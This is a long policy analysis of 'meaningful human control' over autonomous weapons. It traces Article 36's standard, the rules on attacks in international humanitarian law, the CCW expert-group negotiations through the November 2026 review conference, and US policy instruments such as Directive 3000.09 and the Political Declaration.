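# Meaningful human control as a policy response to machine-speed warfare

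## What meaningful human control requires, and how speed affects it

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36, which works on legal controls over weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. It wanted people to have enough information, judgement, power to act and accountability in each attack for the decision to remain theirs. Campaigners, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments have since adopted the idea in some form.

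Human review takes time, but a commander who decides faster than an opponent gains an advantage. Military writers often explain this advantage with the OODA loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Orienting and deciding are the steps in which a person works out what a target is and whether striking it would be lawful, so a force that wants a shorter cycle has a reason to hand those steps to software. The end point is machine-speed warfare, in which sensing, deciding and striking happen faster than a person can review each step.

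The British Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, *JDN 2/11*, recorded a growing body of opinion that the speed, confusion and information overload of modern war might make human response inadequate. It cited automatic defences against rockets and mortar shells as an example, and described the human in the loop as a legal requirement "which we now see being eroded".

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot engage a target without that person's approval, on the loop when the person can only stop an engagement, and out of the loop when the person has no part in it. These positions do not settle what counts as control. Crootof (2016) pointed out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that one state might insist on informed approval of every action, another might settle for oversight and a veto, and another might regard the original programming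 as enough, and all could claim to meet the standard. A person's place in the loop also does not show how much that person understands. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treated "control" as a more precise idea than the loop, partly because the word "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of that control.

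"Attack" has a technical meaning too. In international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, it is the unit of military action on which a commander must make a legal judgement. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, and attaches its main protections for civilians to that unit:

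- Article 51 forbids attacks that nobody has directed at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage.
- Article 52 confines attacks to military objectives. For objects, the test depends on the circumstances at the time, so a house that enemy troops have left may no longer qualify.
- Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and hold back if the harm would be excessive. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

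One attack may include several strikes on several objects, so the law does not require a new human judgement before every shot. How often it does require one depends largely on where one attack ends and the next begins.

### Article 36's standard

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a British doctrine note suggested that this control could be removed. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise a strike. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had appropriately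 assessed the principles of IHL.

The note, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*, did anticipate that testing such software would be very expensive, and that distinction and proportionality involve ambiguities that would be hard for a machine to resolve. Article 36 argued that the note treated a moral judgement as an engineering problem. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and the law has force because people who are free to break it choose not to. The British government has since withdrawn the note and replaced it with newer doctrine.

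Article 36 asked the government to spell out what human control meant, and proposed three minimum requirements. First, operators and planners must have enough information about the target area, why a specific object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting the parameters of a mission is not enough to meet these requirements. A standard that accepted it would exclude no weapon that anyone envisages, because humans would set at least some parameters for all of them.

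Much depends on the words "individual attacks". Article 36 accepted that a single attack may cover several target objects, but it objected to a system that carries out several attacks, each of which needs its own timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. Someone who approves the start of such a series has, at best, considered only the early attacks in this way.

In April 2016 Article 36 developed the standard in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. Moyes began with the premise that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. His second premise was that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. Some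 human control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantial.

The 2016 paper lists four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. It adds the design of the technology and the role of time to the 2013 list. Information about a place goes out of date, so a judgement that was sound at launch may not be sound later.

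The paper argues that the larger the area in which a weapon operates independently, and the longer it does so, the less its user can predict and the less control the user has. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's intentions may change after the attack has begun. The comparison holds only between environments of equal complexity, since a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a smaller area on land. Reaction speed is not a factor in this account, so a weapon that reacts in a fraction of a second inside a small, familiar space may be under firmer control than a slow one that roams for a day.

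*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper by Roff and Moyes for the same meeting, dealt with speed directly. They spread control over three periods: design, acquisition and training before hostilities; the commander's judgement during attacks; and accountability afterwards. They accepted that some systems may operate faster than people can, but held that such systems should still allow timely intervention by a person, a process or another system. "Timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days. This concedes more than it seems to, because no person can intervene within picoseconds. At such speeds the safeguard is itself a machine, and people can exercise control only through what they decided beforehand.

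### How one attack can grow into an operation

Autonomy could also widen what counts as a single attack, the unit to which the standard applies. Article 36 warned in 2016 that weapons able to strike over wider areas and longer periods might lead armed forces to describe ever larger stretches of activity as one attack. A single legal judgement would then cover what used to require many, and an operation might look lawful on its broad expected outcome while containing individual strikes that were violations. National weapons reviews, in which states check new weapons against the law, would be a weak defence because the new weapons would be changing the meaning of the legal terms used to assess them. A force in a hurry also has reason to welcome the wider meaning, since making one judgement before many fast engagements takes very little time.

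Existing law sets a partial limit. Under Article 51 of *Additional Protocol I*, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as one. Elsewhere the boundary is much less certain. The NGO Article 36 gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. While they stay within a bounded area that the commander knows, one judgement about the whole group may be reasonable. As they spread out, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, and eventually knows too little to judge them as a group. The law does not specify when that happens. Roff and Moyes proposed a rule based on orders instead of distances. Under their rule, a weapon may move from one attack to another only if a human orders it to, and orders from the operational or strategic level do not count as control over the tactical attacks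 below.

### Three cases

An automatic anti-missile gun, such as the American Phalanx, defends a ship against missiles that can arrive too fast for a person to respond, sometimes several at once. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, described automatic modes as a way to stop simultaneous threats from overwhelming ships and bases. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this general kind, which had been in service for decades without raising significant questions about their legality. People don't trigger each shot, but they control the system by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate it, and watching it so that they can turn it off.

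Article 36 noted in its 2013 paper that the case for these guns being lawful depends on the operator understanding what the sensors respond to and controlling where and for how long the guns run. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, explains the legal reasoning. An incoming missile is a military objective by its nature and remains one while the gun is switched on, so the person who activates the gun can judge its engagements in advance, as a class. The study groups the available controls into limits on the weapon (its targets, its effects, and the time and space in which it operates), limits on the environment (for instance, keeping civilians out) and supervision by a person who can intervene. People can set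 most of these limits before the weapon fires, so fast engagement alone does not violate the standard.

Limits set in advance also have weaknesses. A limit on target type protects people only as far as the system can recognise the type. Horowitz and Scharre recalled that in 2003, early in the Iraq war, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. UNIDIR cited the 1907 Hague rules on unanchored sea mines and a later protocol on remotely delivered mines as precedents for time limits, but it questioned whether users would simply reactivate a weapon at the end of each period. Reactivation would meet the requirement for a positive human action, but it would meet the requirement for information only if the user checked the area again.

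A munition that searches a town for hours operates slowly, but human control over it is weak. UNIDIR named a similar existing weapon, the Harpy, which loiters over a wide area and attacks without human approval of the specific target. According to the ICRC (2021), the user of an autonomous weapon system does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Not knowing this may be tolerable at sea, but in a town soldiers can leave a house, which then stops being a military objective, or civilians can walk into the street beside it.

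Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. SIPRI placed the start at activation, because from that moment the weapon directly endangers everyone and everything in its area that fits the target profile. If SIPRI is right, the commander who launches the munition must make a judgement that stays valid for hours and across every street within range. SIPRI concluded that planning assumptions alone could not support that judgement where civilians are concentrated, and that the user would also need live supervision and tighter limits on area and time.

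The British doctrine note *JDN 2/11* had come close to the same view. According to the note, predictability tends to fall as missions and surroundings grow more complex, and whoever is legally responsible for a long and complex mission will have to supervise it to some degree, which implies a two-way data link. But an enemy can jam that link, and armed forces find autonomy especially attractive when communications fail. If the link is lost, the standard would seem to require the munition to stop searching, and a force that bought it for use under jamming would object to that requirement.

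The remaining case involves no autonomous weapon. An officer works through a long list of targets proposed by a decision-support system and approves them one by one. The officer is formally in the loop every time, but the arrangement can still fail the standard outright, for the reason given in Moyes's premise about the button. Horowitz and Scharre imagined a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon with each press. A human fires the weapon, but the control is far from meaningful. Crootof called such a person a "human rubber stamp" and likely a legal and moral scapegoat.

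A person can rely on machine-produced information and still have meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to act and relies entirely on sensors and computers to see it. Horowitz and Scharre counted this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation. The officer with the list needs comparable knowledge about every entry: why the software proposed it, what is near it, and what the strike would do. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways a controller can fall short: ignorance of the system, poor awareness of the situation, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Pressure to clear the list leaves the officer less time to correct any of these problems.

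Speed does undermine meaningful human control when the targets are a list of buildings, vehicles and people. The gun's operator can think in advance about one kind of object, in one place, for a short time. The officer can't do this for the list, because each entry needs a separate judgment, made while everyone is in a hurry.

### Is the standard too vague, or unnecessary?

Crootof reported that several states at the UN expert meetings called meaningful human control "too vague, subjective and unclear". Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a definition it would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appeared to solve the problem. Article 36 replied in 2016 that critics had focused on the wrong word. It argued that "effective", "sufficient" and "appropriate", the term the United States had chosen for its own policy, are just as vague until someone specifies the form of control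 they require. "Meaningful" marks a threshold that states still have to negotiate. UNIDIR similarly noted in 2014 that IHL treaties already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

This argument is persuasive as a defence of opening negotiations, but it is less useful to a commander who must decide how large an area is too large. Article 36 conceded that its key elements do not immediately answer such questions. Amoroso and Tamburrini observed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of the standard have not settled its content.

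A definition of meaningful human control strict enough to settle hard cases may also forbid anti-missile guns, which hardly anyone wants to give up. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour strict limits, called for full awareness of the target area, sufficient time for deliberation and a means to abort the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Crootof added that requiring active human thought in every engagement could expose troops to needless risk, since a defensive system may engage a threat before anyone knows it is there. She also argued that requiring approval of every action in cyber defence would be a dangerous impediment.

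The rival view is that states need no new standard because existing law already governs these weapons. Alistair Burt, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2013 that IHL was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban. Horowitz and Scharre distinguished two ways that meaningful human control could relate to that law. It may be only a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply, or it may be an additional requirement, so that a weapon would be illegal without it even if its use met every existing rule. Anyone who holds the second view has to say what problem the existing rules leave unsolved. Horowitz and Scharre found three possible answers in the debate: a malfunction for which nobody is accountable, the loss of human moral responsibility, and weapons that are lawful when they work but very dangerous when they fail. Crootof wanted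 the existing rules to be a minimum that the standard could add to, but she rejected any interpretation that increased human control by putting soldiers and civilians in greater danger.

Article 36 could point out to the minister that existing law neither expressly prohibits fully autonomous attacks nor expressly requires meaningful human control, and that his own government's doctrine writers had read it as permitting what ministers promised never to do. Experts at a June 2019 workshop, whose views SIPRI summarised, were similarly divided. Some thought that better technology could one day reduce the need for human control during an attack, while others thought that IHL requires human judgement in context, whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted, as a minimum, controls on the weapon's parameters, its environment and the interaction between person and machine. This agreement may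 not last, because the first group sees these controls as a response to technical shortcomings that engineers may overcome, and a force that wants to decide faster has a strong incentive to claim that they have been overcome.

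## Human control in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments took up the idea of human control in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework in Geneva that bans or restricts particular weapons. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which ran from 2014 to 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure that their use is lawful. The principles mention a responsible chain of human command and control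 but do not require meaningful human control over an attack.

Some states had rejected "meaningful" early on as vague or subjective. A legal objection also continued after the word was dropped. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the GGE's last session of that year, at which Israel said it opposed even the milder phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to require continuous control while the weapon operates. Norway acknowledged that some delegations suspected a new legal standard. The group therefore kept looking for softer wording. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists, among possible points of agreement, that a human should exercise judgement over the operational context. In 2023 the group agreed that "control" was needed to uphold the law, without specifying human control.

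### The draft of December 2025

The parties then gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states in its central clause that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) comply with international law.

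Article 36's term "meaningful" sets a minimum quality of control, while the draft's "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary with the situation and does not specify who decides what a situation requires. The draft also treats control as a means of complying with the law, whereas Article 36 wanted it in every attack. Delegates were still arguing about what "context-appropriate" meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

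The draft is more concrete about how states should ensure this control. It lists these measures:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
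- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Most of these measures would limit a machine-speed operation without slowing it. A commander can set the target types, area and duration before launch, and the weapon can then engage as fast as its sensors allow. But a cap on the number of engagements would slow a force facing hundreds of targets, because a weapon that reached its cap would have to stop until a person authorised more. The cap would also make it harder to use one approval to cover a whole operation.

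The rule on mission parameters would slow adaptation, because software that learns during a battle could not add a new kind of target to its list until someone approved the change. Human legal assessment would cause delay only if a person had to make it during the fighting, and the draft does not specify when. A self-destruct timer would satisfy the deactivation measure even if the operator had lost contact with the weapon. The draft uses "should" for all of the measures, which makes them recommendations.

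The ICRC wanted binding rules. In 2021 it proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It proposed that other autonomous weapons be limited in their targets, duration, area and scale of use, used only where civilians are absent, and supervised by people able to intervene. In 2026 it asked the GGE to restore an earlier limit on targets, which allowed only objects that are military by nature. This would rule out a house that counts as a target only while enemy troops are in it. The ICRC also told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that this does not necessarily mean direct control of the weapon itself.

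### "Control and human judgment"

For the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, In den Bosch suggested changing the key phrase "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the original, but clearly applies only to "judgment" in the new version. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session on 1 September, urged states to keep "human" linked to both.

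Britain supported the change. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs, and that keeping human judgement in applying the law is essential. Israel also welcomed it, because people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. Norway was "very skeptical" and called the reversal a major concession, because it saw a risk that autonomy would shrink the human role in the use of force. Pakistan objected that only people set an area, a time limit or a target profile. If the text requires "control" without saying whose, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.

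The chair tried to meet this concern in the next sentence, which stated that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Greece accepted the new order because of this clarification. Norway and Pakistan objected that a single determination before launch might satisfy the proviso. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, which requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan warned that a state could make the determination in good faith and meet the requirement, however little ability it had to restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel objected that the proviso might instead require a human determination in each specific use, which it said IHL does not demand.

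Ireland proposed a clause saying that people should stay able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the clause would not require constant control, but that whenever the law calls for a judgement, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system.

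Singapore's example is a good argument against constant intervention, but air defence is also where a judgement made beforehand is most likely to remain sound. Ireland's clause would matter more for a munition that searches a town for hours. A text loose enough to allow the air defence system could also allow the munition to operate without any later human check.

The redraft also omitted the limit on the number of engagements, the measure most likely to make a fast weapon pause for reauthorisation. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for the limit to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that setting a number of engagements before reauthorisation was a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

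Delegations also disagreed about whether every measure on the list was required. Israel described the measures as practical tools for use where appropriate, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, and Pakistan did not want a menu from which states could choose at their convenience.

### The report of 4 September 2026

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had removed the paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called the draft the minimum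 basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions.

The United States said it was largely satisfied with the overall approach. It described the remaining work as the technical task of stating legal principles accurately and clearly marking anything in the text that was not a legal principle, bearing in mind that the delegations belonged to different treaties.

The next day's changes went further than that description suggests. On 26 September the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, behind closed doors, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency's account of the *Post* report, lists what the two delegations removed:

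- language requiring the weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a provision on ethical considerations;
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The review requirement would have slowed machine-speed operations the most, because it put a person between the identification of a target and the strike.

The *Post* relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. Other evidence supports its account of the timing and, less firmly, of who was responsible. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so any deletion of them must have come later. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026), cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Austria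 complained publicly the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The *Post* is probably right that Washington and Moscow led the changes, but this evidence does not show which of them wanted each deletion.

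Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, but both had explained their general positions. According to Le Poidevin, Washington held that IHL already provides a framework and preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, another Reuters story, added that Washington wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. This approach would also let each state decide how much delay to tolerate. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

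Turkey put a similar reservation on record a few hours before the group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The reversed phrase stayed in the text adopted that night.

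The report's definition changed as well. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the adopted wording, which covers a system that can, without its human operator stepping in, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft did not require loss of life. The ICRC (2026) had warned states in a working paper before the session not to weaken the definition or narrow it. In den Bosch recorded his understanding that capability is decisive, so a weapon that can kill comes under the definition whenever a force uses it.

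Another of his clarifications matters more for fast operations. A weapon falls within the definition if the commander names only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to engage, but it appears to fall outside if the commander has picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. The text does not seem to specify how large or dispersed that group may be, a question Article 36 had raised about a spreading group of vehicles.

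Sari thought the definition might be very broad in another respect. It depends on what a system can do, so it could cover sensors and analytical software just because they might supply information to a weapon, and states might then have to review these for legality. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve still seems to fall outside it, since a person intervenes before each strike.

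In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result", while Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The group had agreed on a definition and a set of elements after more than a decade of talks, but partly by removing or loosening provisions that would have required a person to act at a particular moment.

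### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Most governments wanted a treaty. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution had called for completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour. The United States and Russia opposed it, as Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. The Assembly can pass a resolution over their objections, but the resolution does not bind them. Halfway through the review conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

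Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

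The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference asked the group of experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The group is to continue its work until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*.

Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the *Guardian* emphasised Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed US and Russian opposition. The AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the outcome as opening a path to an international agreement, but the Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler described it as a "minimal consensus"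 in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

The new mandate moves the group from formulating elements to drafting an instrument. But the consensus rule lets any opponent of a treaty veto both the content and the legal form. Supporters of a treaty can also veto a weak text, but that would leave them with no text. They accepted a diluted report in September and a diluted mandate in November.

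States could negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

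## Voluntary commitments by the United States and the REAIM summits

A government that opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons can still commit publicly to how its own forces will behave. Other governments can object if it breaks that commitment, but the commitment is not legally binding. The United States, which argued in Geneva for a non-binding agreement, first set rules for its own armed forces and later invited other states to adopt similar ones.

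### Directive 3000.09

The American standard is slightly older than Article 36's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

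The directive's requirement mainly concerns design and preparation. It requires that the weapon, together with its training and doctrine, give people the opportunity to use their judgement, whereas Article 36's test is what particular people knew and decided before a particular attack.

The directive permits autonomous weapon systems and sets out how officials may approve them, but it does not require a person to approve each engagement. Even an operator who supervises the weapon need only be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so some mistaken engagements may happen first. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version had missed an opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities.

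Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or request further input. This resembles Moyes's argument that control weakens as a weapon operates over a larger area and for longer. But the directive sets no maximum period or area, so a commander who intends a day-long search of a large area could meet this requirement, though the law of war might still forbid the attack.

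It also adds an approval procedure with designated officials, which meaningful human control lacks. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it before fielding. They check that the system allows appropriate human judgement, that its testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

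Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects, not people.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The exemption for defensive systems, which covers guns like the Phalanx, is easy to justify because an operator can judge the guns' targets in advance. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the meaning of "specific target group", which under the directive includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The Geneva report of September 2026 makes almost the same distinction, and it too leaves unclear whether a formation that disperses still counts as a group.

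The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the general requirement that designs allow for human judgement. Urgent need is most likely in wartime, when the pressure to move quickly is also greatest. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes targets to an officer therefore seems to be exempt, unless it is part of a weapon system.

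### The order to rewrite the directive

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But the memo does not seem to have cancelled the directive. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, still described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy on these weapons.

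Gallego wrote because President Trump had just ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it and required a review of the text every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the experts in Geneva adopted their report. No updated version appears to have become public by early December.

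The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A force could meet that definition by noticing a bad strike and correcting the software afterwards, with no human decision before the strike. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, which mentions human oversight only to accuse competitors of neglecting it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observed that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

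Three months after this demand for reliability, American diplomats reportedly helped to delete the word "reliable" from the Geneva text. The United States evidently wants reliable weapons, so it was more likely objecting to accepting an international standard for them.

Gallego worried that a hasty revision would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked how the department would guard against adversaries who trick new systems into such errors, and whether the new directive would address faulty recommendations from decision-support software. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the answers. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

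Some members of Congress want to write the standard into law, which would make it harder for an administration to drop. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would codify the existing review. The bill would also require weapons to allow supervision and termination by an operator, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not detail what human judgement would look like. Most of these requirements concern equipment that a person could use, but none guarantees that the person will have time to use it.

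### The Political Declaration

The United States presented the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The declaration called for accountable use of AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". Measures in this first version called for states to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons, and for personnel to exercise appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgement, in developing and using military AI.

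The revised text of November 2023 drops the measure on nuclear weapons. It keeps the measure on appropriate care but removes the reference to human judgement. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on every measure but do not explain either deletion, although Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped to develop the Declaration.

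Ten measures remain. States should conduct legal reviews or take similar steps, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, limit unintended bias, define each system's purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to respond when it behaves in unintended ways, for example by deactivating it. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure on senior oversight covers development and deployment but not use. They also note that the safeguards don't have to be human, giving the example of a space rocket's automatic self-destruct system, which reacts much faster than a person monitoring the launch.

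The Declaration's measure on training comes closest to human control. People who use military AI, or approve its use, should understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The Declaration covers all military AI, from payroll software to targeting, so this measure applies to the officer with a long list of proposed targets. The American directive and the Geneva definition both seem to leave that officer out. But training does not give the officer more time, and the Declaration does not address how long a decision should take.

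Support grew quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. The journalist Amber Wang reported 45 less than two weeks later, and Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gave the total as 47 on 22 November. The total had reached 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups.

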